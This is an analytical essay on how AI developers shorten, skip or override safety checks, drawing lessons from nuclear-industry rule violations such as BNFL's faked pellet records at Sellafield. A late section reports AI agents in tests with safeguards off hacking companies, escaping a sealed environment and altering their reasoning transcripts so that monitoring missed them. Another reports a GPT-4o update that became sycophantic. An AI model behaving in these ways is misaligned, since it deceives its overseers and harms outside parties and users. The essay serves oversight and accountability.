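In *Assessing the likelihood of violation behaviour* (1996), Williams himself tried to extend this approach to violations. He listed "violation producing conditions" and tried to estimate basic probabilities of non-compliance. He found that people's compliance appeared to depend on how likely they thought they were to be caught, how inconvenient the rule was, and what others around them did. He concluded that it "might well be possible, in due course" to quantify such influences. Bell and Holroyd's review 13 years later picked out 17 potentially useful methods. It describes only one of them, a nuclear method called INTENT, as focused on errors of intention, and reports little evidence that anyone used the method.

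The main obstacle is probably a lack of data. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a study of computer storage, gives the standard definition of a human error probability as observed errors divided by opportunities for error. This figure is hard to obtain even for ordinary errors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) notes that in 2004 its risk working group named the scarcity of data on human performance as a significant challenge. ONR warns that operating records may understate failure rates because people under-report. Under-reporting is surely worse for violations, which people have reason to hide. The violation rate may also change when a new manager arrives or a rival announces a product, so last year's figure may be of little use in predicting the rate for the next launch.

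ONR, the British nuclear regulator, therefore expects a nuclear site to carry out a qualitative "error and violation analysis" of the tasks its safety depends on before it produces a numerical estimate. The site should identify the violations it can reasonably foresee, work out the consequences of each, and show how the design of the plant or the task would reveal the violation or limit its effects. The analysis should describe the work as people actually do it, which may differ from the written procedure. ONR adds that recent court judgments require employers to think deliberately about risks that are not obvious.

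HSE warns against giving precise, usually very low, probabilities of human failure without documenting the assumptions and data behind them. HSE's *Techniques for addressing rule violations in the offshore industries* (2000) took a qualitative approach and aimed to give non-specialists ways to find out why people break rules.

A site might try to avoid the question by assuming that people always fail and showing that the total risk is still acceptable. ONR is wary of this too. The argument works only if the analysts have found every possible human failure and every dependency, and it gives the site no reason to fix the conditions that make people fail.

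### What a developer would have to record

To estimate v, an AI developer would first need to know how many times its rules required each check. ONR considers it good practice for a nuclear site to keep a list of all the human actions its safety case relies on that also records who is responsible for each and where to find evidence of compliance. A similar list at an AI developer would supply this number, the denominator in the estimate.

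Calculating the numerator requires defining a completed check. If the rule is only "red-team the model", a single afternoon of testing counts. The developer would need to specify which version staff must test, how much effort is required and who must do the work, then compare those requirements with automatic logs. A signature alone isn't enough, because a person who skips a test can still sign the form. The record should separate deliberate omissions from accidents and authorised exceptions. It should also show how late the project was and which other checks staff skipped on the same launch, since the calculations above depend heavily on both.

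The reasons for skipping or shortening a check are also worth recording, because a high value of v might mean that the rule needs rewriting. According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to bad procedures, including ones that were out of date or impossible to follow.

Anonymous surveys could reveal violations that don't appear in the logs, but the answers depend on the question. In the petrochemical survey that Reason describes, the 4,000 respondents reported using procedures for 80 per cent of safety-critical and quality-critical jobs, yet only 58 per cent said they had the procedures open in front of them while they worked.

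Even with perfect records, a developer would need a long time to show that it rarely skips a check, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights proved little. After 20 launches in a row with the check properly done, the true rate of skipping could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive results with no skipped check. A developer could reach 300 sooner by counting several different checks from each launch, but checks that share a deadline are not independent, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

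Until it has such data, a developer can calculate its safety claim for several values of v. In its principles, ONR similarly asks sites to justify their assumptions about operators' behaviour and to analyse how much the result depends on them. With 20 clean launches and a check that misses 1 per cent of flaws, the developer could not rule out a 15 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw getting through.

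## Testing shortened to meet a launch date

The best-documented case of an AI company shortening its safety tests to meet a launch date is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. The model was the company's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post first reported the shortened testing that July, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted.

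### One week for GPT-4o

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush the new tests because the company's leaders had already set a launch date. They spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. One of the three complained that the company had arranged the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

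OpenAI confirmed the most important part of this anonymous complaint. A representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the evaluations took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but maintained that a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

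The representative also described preparations that make the single week of testing look less reckless. In April he had warned company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

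The fallback plan was a sensible control, because a manager who can launch something on the day whatever the tests find has less reason to argue with the testers. The plan also makes the party a little less damning, since OpenAI would have had a product to celebrate either way. But it only works if the tests find the problem, and rushed tests are more likely to miss it. The launch date also left less time for review. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group in advance that it would have a limited period to analyse the results.

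The week was also only part of GPT-4o's testing. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes working with more than 100 external red-teamers from early March to late June 2024. Outsiders were therefore attacking versions of the model for about two months before the launch and for weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned features that OpenAI held back, in which case it was not late. In the first of the four phases, ten people tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. These early tests were limited because the company may change a model a good deal between a March checkpoint and a May launch.

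If a week was enough to complete every evaluation the framework called for, OpenAI shortened a test without breaking a rule. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, has described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, before the GPT-4o evaluations, so his remark is not evidence about them, but it suggests that OpenAI had also rushed earlier safety work.

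OpenAI's own staff seem to have disliked the experience. The representative recalled the team saying "Let's not do it again", and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Days for o3

Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing times had become very short, citing eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) recounts that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, when they would normally expect several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the six months given to GPT-4 with the days given to a new model, o3. The sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

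Eight people is a respectable number of sources for a story of this kind, and it helps that they did not all work for the same employer. But it is still one story, and because Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles repeated it within days, the evidence can look broader than it is. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), crediting the Financial Times, lists the cut in testing under 10 April 2025 in a timeline of OpenAI's actions. That is about when the newspaper published its story, and OpenAI presumably made any decisions behind it earlier.

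The comparison with GPT-4 also needs some care, because six months was the model's whole testing period, while "just days" describes the time particular testers had. A company could spend two months testing a model and still give one outside group only the last five days. GPT-4 was also a new kind of model, and its six months probably included time to build tests that OpenAI could later reuse. However, the eight people were comparing their own experience of earlier and later models, and their account is fairly strong on that narrower point.

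According to the Financial Times, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If similar dangers in later models take as long to find, a test lasting a few days will usually miss them.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to efficiency gains from automated tests. This reply is reasonable in principle, but matching six months of work in one week would require a speed-up of about 26 times. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the sources described fewer resources as well as less time, so if they are right, the automated tests had to make up for both.

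OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how much testing it does on each model, such as the hours of expert work and the number of attacks attempted. Without these figures, outsiders can only compare dates.

### What the testers had in front of them

Two further complaints in the Financial Times story concern what OpenAI tested, and more time alone would not answer either of them.

Testers often worked on checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model, rather than on the version that the public would get. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true of o3, and the company could check it by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version. It was less true of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator, never had access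 to the version OpenAI deployed, even though testing lasted six months. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the limits the evaluator had found in earlier versions.

It is still normal to test checkpoints. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints for a broad set of assessments, including offensive hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. A list of topics doesn't show how thoroughly each was examined, how many days each team had, or how much the model changed afterwards.

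The other complaint was about fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on specialised data. Evaluators fine-tune a model to find out what a determined misuser could get from it, because an ordinary test may understate its abilities. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models for misuse such as developing biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for OpenAI's o3-mini model mentions that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for newer models.

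OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, that it follows best practice, and that it documents its methods openly. This addresses the charge that it broke an industry rule, but not that it failed to do what it had said it would do. If the newspaper is right, this was closer to skipping a test than shortening one, and the speed of the remaining tests could not make up for it.

| Model | Reported testing time | Source | OpenAI's reply |
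|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times, via The Decoder | – |
| GPT-4o (2024), preparedness evaluations | One week | Washington Post, via Sun Journal | A week was enough, and the company "didn't cut corners" |
| GPT-4o (2024), external red-teaming | Early March to late June, including several weeks after launch | OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Financial Times, via The Decoder | Automated tests are more efficient, and the balance between speed and thoroughness is good |

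All of these figures concern OpenAI, perhaps only because its staff and testers have talked to reporters more than other companies' have. The figures are not evidence that its competitors test for longer.

### Safety reports that arrive late

Outsiders learn which tests a company ran mainly from its safety report, which is most useful before people start relying on the model. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, on 2 February 2025 and the model GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, both without a safety report. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate report because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability.

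A late report does not prove that testing was late, because the company may have finished testing weeks earlier and been slow to write up the results. Writing up takes staff time at the busiest point of a launch, and it is easy to put off because the product works without it. Until the report is published, nobody outside the company can tell whether the testing was thorough or hasty.

CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that specialises in red-teaming AI systems, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding problems, and a threefold increase may not matter much if the predecessor rarely failed. Still, a safety report ought to confirm or dispute such a result. Without one, customers could not know whether OpenAI had missed the weakness or had seen it and judged it acceptable.

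California's law has since narrowed this option for large developers by requiring the summary of a risk assessment no later than the model's launch.

### Whether short tests have caused harm

It is much easier to show that OpenAI ran short tests than to show that they hurt anyone. To blame a short test for some harm, an investigator would have to show that the flaw existed before launch, that a longer test would have found it, and that the company would then have acted on the finding. The public evidence does not establish all three for any of these models. The Post described no harm from GPT-4o, and staff had expected the model to pass. SplxAI found a weakness in GPT-4.1, but its result does not show that more time would have revealed the weakness or that OpenAI would have delayed the launch to fix it. The flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is not conclusive evidence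 either, because the company had no specific test for flattery to shorten.

None of this shows that the short tests were safe, since a few launches without visible harm provide little evidence about rare dangers. It is fair to criticize OpenAI for giving outsiders too little information to judge whether a week, or a few days, of testing was enough.

In August 2026 OpenAI also postponed the release of a model called Astra while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. The delay came after OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies. Fifteen state attorneys general had just warned the company that it might have broken the law, and a congressman wanted its chief executive to testify. Because of this outside pressure, the delay is weak evidence of what happens when only the testers ask for more time.

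### The fuel pellets at Sellafield

A shortened test at least leaves a true record, so people who know that it took a week can decide how much to trust it. They can't do this if the record describes a test that nobody carried out. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, discovered such records in 1999 at its Sellafield site in north-west England.

A small plant there made reactor fuel from a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides, pressed into pellets about a centimetre across. According to POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, a pellet that was too wide would not fit into its metal tube, and one that was too narrow could move around and possibly cause the tube to collapse. An automatic laser gauge measured the diameter of every pellet. The customers had also asked for a second check, so workers took about 5 per cent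 of the pellets that had passed, measured them again by hand, and typed the results into a spreadsheet.

Some workers copied figures from earlier spreadsheets instead of taking measurements. They changed the lot and batch numbers to make each sheet look genuine, according to *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*. Four of the plant's five shifts were involved to some extent. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, concluded from the official investigation that the practice had effectively been routine since 1996.

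On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed that the records for successive lots looked alike. Real measurements vary slightly at random, which makes long runs of identical figures very unlikely. The team member was an agency contractor whom BNFL later hired permanently, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2001). Plant managers heard about the similarities on 25 August, and a worker confessed on 3 September. BNFL informed the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the part of HSE that regulated nuclear sites, on 10 September. The Independent newspaper had told BNFL that same day that it planned to publish the story.

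The inspectors needed statistical analysis to find the rest of the copied data. Green Action, a Japanese group that campaigned against the fuel, notes in its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) that this analysis missed one lot, because someone had copied a large block of figures into a different part of the new spreadsheet and the method did not check for that.

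The inspectors could not establish a motive. HSE (2001) lists the contributory factors as the plant's poor ergonomic design, the tedium of the job, and the ease with which workers could manipulate the data system. The tedium is plausible. Green Action's figures for one Japanese reactor, about 700,000 pellets in 204 lots, work out to about 3,400 pellets per lot, so a 5 per cent sample meant measuring about 170 pellets and typing in the results each time. All of them had already passed the automatic check, so a worker could reasonably have thought the exercise pointless.

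Production pressure may have played a part too, but the evidence for it is weaker. The World Socialist Web Site mentions that the workload had increased. Green Action argues that the underlying problem was that BNFL struggled to make pellets to its customers' specifications. A tolerance of 10 micrometres either way led to so many rejections for one German order that Siemens, which had set the limit, relaxed it to 13. Green Action also says the plant took a year to make about four tonnes of fuel for Japan, when it could have produced eight. But the group was not neutral, since it had gone to court to keep the fuel out of a Japanese reactor, and slow production can have many causes. For some of the German fuel, the explanation was more mundane, as a computer error wiped out the data and the next shift copied old figures to fill the gap.

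The inspectors judged the fuel safe to use because the automatic gauge had measured every pellet. Green Action disputed how far these measurements showed that the fuel was safe. BNFL had set the gauge to take all three readings near the middle of each 13-millimetre pellet instead of along its length, and the inspectors had not known this. The chief inspector told a parliamentary committee that it made no difference to safety.

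The faked check still hurt BNFL badly. A German utility shut down its Unterweser reactor to replace the fuel, and Japan stopped further imports. BNFL's chief executive left, and the government postponed a partial sale of the company that it had hoped would raise £1.5 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Customers who had caught BNFL inventing one set of measurements had little reason to trust its other paperwork. An AI developer would probably face the same reaction if its staff were found to have filed results for a test they never ran, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

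The regulator kept the plant shut and required BNFL to correct the checking process, remove the plant's managers, replace or retrain its operators, and produce a safety case before restarting. BNFL dismissed four of the workers involved according to POST, or five according to Nuclear Engineering International. The inspectors made 15 recommendations, and Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL meets safety targets* describes how they checked whether BNFL had carried them out. They examined records, inspected the plant and its new procedures, and interviewed staff up to the new chief executive. They accepted the last of the changes in December 2000, 15 months after the plant had closed.

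BNFL had by then built a much larger fuel plant at Sellafield, whose design avoided many of the awkward and tedious features of the old check. Retraining can teach people not to copy figures, but removing the reason and the opportunity is more reliable. If an AI developer's evaluators type test scores into a form by hand, they have the same opportunity that BNFL's workers had, and automatic logs would remove much of it.

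## Exceptions, missing approvals and overruled findings

Automatic logs can show that a test took place, but someone still has to decide whether a model may go ahead without an approval, against the testers' advice or with a safeguard switched off. Companies rarely publish these decisions. Much of what outsiders know about missing approvals comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk alleges that OpenAI's leaders shifted to making money without his knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). Former staff and directors testified about the company's safety reviews. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to find witnesses who would make OpenAI seem careless.

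### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In 2021, before any law required it, the two companies created a process for reviewing new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a policy paper for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the board had to review it before its "first release or downstream deployment". For each review, the companies' teams prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft ran a separate review once the model was part of a product.

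In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the New Yorker, the users did not know they were trying GPT-4, and OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test.

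In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft disputed it. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record. Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam Online. Its earlier denial may have been an honest mistake, since a skipped board review leaves no file for a spokesman to check.

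Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, cited the India test at the trial as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes, Courthouse News reported. She did not think the model itself was very dangerous. She argued, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, that the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still weak. Her argument is sensible, because a harmless shortcut easily becomes a habit. But Microsoft ran the test, and if OpenAI did advise against it, the incident mainly shows that OpenAI could not make its partner wait.

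It is not publicly clear who at Microsoft approved the test, so classifying the violation is partly guesswork. It may have been situational, because Microsoft was in a hurry to bring AI to its search engine. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lokmat Times, OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too early, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. That warning concerned the wider launch, but the same hurry could easily have affected the test. Alternatively, the violation may have been closer to routine. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Staff who had run such trials for two years could have seen a newer model as an upgrade rather than a deployment that needed review.

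Some users in India seem to have encountered the chatbot's strange behaviour months before it became widely known, according to Fortune (2023). Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dates the problems to November 2022. These users may have been talking to GPT-4 or to an earlier model, so their complaints do not show that the missing approval caused any harm, but they did give Microsoft an early warning. In February 2023, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and claimed that he was unhappily married. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. A serious review of the Indian complaints might have led Microsoft to set the same limit before the wider launch.

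OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body with the power to fire Altman, was also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman did not tell the directors about the India test. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. If this is right, Altman gave the directors a false report, but OpenAI may have held back the other two enhancements rather than release them without approval.

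OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. OpenAI later published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" (Fortune, 2024). The review attributed the firing to a loss of trust. This finding concerns the directors' motives and doesn't establish whether particular models had the approvals they needed. Trust and safety oversight are also hard to separate completely, because directors can't supervise a safety review if they can't trust what they are told about it.

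### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said in a video deposition that Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the board reviewed the model. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

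A 2023 memo by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, appears to support Murati's account but provides little independent evidence for it. The 52-page memo, which he sent to the company's independent directors, accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and one section covered what Altman had told Murati about Kwon and the safety board. When an OpenAI lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

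Murati's account is therefore effectively the only one. It is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not of what the lawyers had told Altman. Altman may have lied, or he may have misunderstood or exaggerated something a lawyer said. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes his statement as incorrect, which is more cautious wording than some other reports use. Murati described her criticism of him as "completely management related".

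Altman's alleged conclusion could have been right. The joint board's rule applied to models that reached certain capability thresholds. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, so someone could reasonably argue that a revised version added too little capability to need another review. Without knowing the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell whether that argument would have succeeded.

The way the question came up is still worrying. A decision that a rule does not apply has the same effect as an exception, but nobody has to take responsibility for waiving the requirement. When the decision is passed on by word of mouth, someone can also break the rule by mistake because a colleague misreported the decision. If Altman had knowingly misreported the lawyers' view and Murati had believed him, she would have released the model without a required review while thinking she was following the rules. Asking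 Kwon took very little time, but a company can't count on every executive to be suspicious enough to ask. A short written decision from the legal department, sent directly to the people preparing the launch, would have made asking unnecessary.

### The change to Grok's instructions

At xAI, an employee avoided a review altogether. On 14 May 2025, the company's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's message. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this had violated its internal policies and that the person had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes.

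The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect changes to them, set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review. Only the review requirement would have stopped the change in advance. The other two measures help people notice a bad change sooner, which is still useful when a chatbot answers the public all day.

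xAI did not name the employee or give a motive, and nothing in its statement suggests that a deadline was involved. If the company's account is accurate, the change was a deliberate violation, but there is too little information to say which type. It does not seem to have been the first of its kind. In February 2025, Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, had blamed an employee for another change to Grok's instructions that the company had not approved, and said that the employee had thought it would help. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the review existed mostly on paper. A rule that employees must not change a prompt alone is much weaker than a system that does not let them.

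At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This may well be true, but the comparison was convenient for OpenAI because xAI had publicly admitted to a failed review the year before.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". It went ahead because users who had tried the update responded well. The company admitted this in its own review, which Georgetown Law quotes, after withdrawing the update on 29 April.

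The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. People reported that it praised an absurd business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional dependence. It estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare responses of this kind could affect many people.

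OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had not asked its hands-on testers to look for it, and none of its evaluations before the launch measured it. The testers could report only a vague unease, while the people who favoured the launch had encouraging figures from users.

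Those figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later found that this had weakened another training signal that kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to please users tends to get good reactions from them, whether or not it is good for them, so the trial mostly confirmed that the training had worked. The testers were paying attention to something other than users' reactions, so their opinion deserved more weight than a simple comparison of the evidence would suggest.

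OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the update may have seemed reasonable at the time. Testers probably have minor doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have postponed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so a short delay would have done little harm.

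OpenAI has not said who decided to release the update. Georgetown Law lists the approval process and who was responsible for it among its open questions. There is no public evidence that the testers had a veto, so releasing the update was probably not a violation. It was a mild form of override, because the testers had expressed doubt without identifying a danger. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and did not blame a deadline. That focus is still a kind of commercial pressure, since a chatbot that people enjoy is easier to sell.

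In the same review, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the model's measurements looked good. It also said it would expand its evaluations and let more users test models before release. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

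### The risk evaluation of Bard

Google's reviewers reportedly reached a much clearer conclusion about Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they had found Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, had overruled this risk evaluation by members of her own team. Google had opened Bard to the public in March 2023.

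Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. These leaders then approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

Both accounts could be true, since Gennai could have lengthened the list of risks while setting aside the conclusion that Bard was not ready. That conclusion matters because every new product has a list of risks, and executives are used to approving launches despite them. An executive who reads that the reviewers advise against a launch has to decide whether to disagree. If Gennai's account is right, the people entitled to make the decision made it, so Google may have overridden a safety finding without violating its rules. But several of those people came from the parts of the company that wanted a product to compete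 with ChatGPT.

Google's reply also relies on the word "experimental". Microsoft called its use of GPT-4 in India a test and the first release of the new Bing a preview. Limiting a launch can reduce the risk, since fewer people are exposed and the company can fix problems before expanding access. In its 2023 policy paper, Microsoft included gradual release among the ways it managed the risks of Bing's chatbot. But the protection comes from restricting who can use a model and watching what happens. If much of the public can use a product, calling it an experiment doesn't make its bad advice any less dangerous to follow.

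### Safeguards switched off for internal use

The cases so far have concerned models that reached the public. Developers also use their most capable models in-house before release. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026 that these models often lack important safeguards. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that such models have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan suggested that weak red-teaming and running models with "cyber safeguards off" might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific one.

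OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off in the July 2026 test that ended with its agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models hacked three companies in tests run without the safety monitoring and classifiers (automatic filters) it uses on public versions.

These admissions show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. They concern tests, whereas Chan's claim seems to cover internal use in general, including everyday research and programming. A day before the briefing, Chan and Manning published a paper with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. The paper is about the future risk that AI could speed up its own development. The remarks about missing safeguards came from the briefing, so the paper is not evidence that these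 co-authors confirmed Chan's claim.

Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a test. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking also hides how well the model can hack. If evaluators left the filter on, they might conclude that the model was incapable when it was only restricted, and the company might then give it too little protection. This reason does not justify turning off monitoring, because monitoring does not limit what the model can do, and staff need it more when the filters are off.

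Leaving every safeguard on might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because monitoring also has to work. According to Gioino, OpenAI's report on the incident showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Manning said that the agents had tried to hide their actions by altering the transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as very unreliable. The agents had also escaped from their sealed test environment, the protection that matters most when the others are off.

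Switching off a safeguard counts as an exception only if a rule required the safeguard. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level, so staff could test a model at the High level without them and break no rule. If a company requires safeguards internally, a standing permission to switch them off for every test would be close to a routine violation, even if each engineer believed someone had approved it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attributed these decisions to a deadline, and Gioino's report does not identify who made them.

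An exception for a particular test would at least make someone consider what should replace the missing safeguard. The person who grants it could require a stronger sandbox, a human watching the run, or a time limit, and could insist that staff restore the safeguards before using the model for anything else. Otherwise, a configuration that evaluators needed for one afternoon can remain in place for months of ordinary work, especially if the filters it disables are slow or get in the way.

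Chan also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model internally. A company could truthfully report that its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, even though its own staff and agents had been using the model without those filters for weeks. Approval just before the public launch comes too late to control such use.

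## Rules rewritten before they bind

An exception leaves the requirement in place for the next model. If a company instead rewrites its framework before a model is considered for release, it removes the requirement, and anyone who later looks for a violation will find none.

Frameworks need to change as models do. When Anthropic wrote its first one in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces (Anthropic, 2026). They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. A company that could never amend its framework would still be testing for the dangers of 2023. But a correction that engineers have long wanted and a concession made to meet a launch deadline can be hard to tell apart from the text alone, since each may change only a few words.

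### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed ASL-3 protections. These included the ASL-3 Security Standard, which addressed theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

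In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk", which includes theft by employees, and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 (2025), which took effect on 14 May, covered only "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill and fell outside the standard.

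Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 eight days later, as its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic explained the change in a log reprinted in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the model's restrictions, is more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thinks the few employees who could steal the weights add little to the risk. The other capability that required ASL-3 security was doing the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and there Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor.

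This reasoning has a gap, because outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still promised protection against organised criminals, and it is hard to protect well against them without also preventing misuse of the accounts they would most like to hijack. How much the change matters depends on how many employees could request access, and the policy gives no number.

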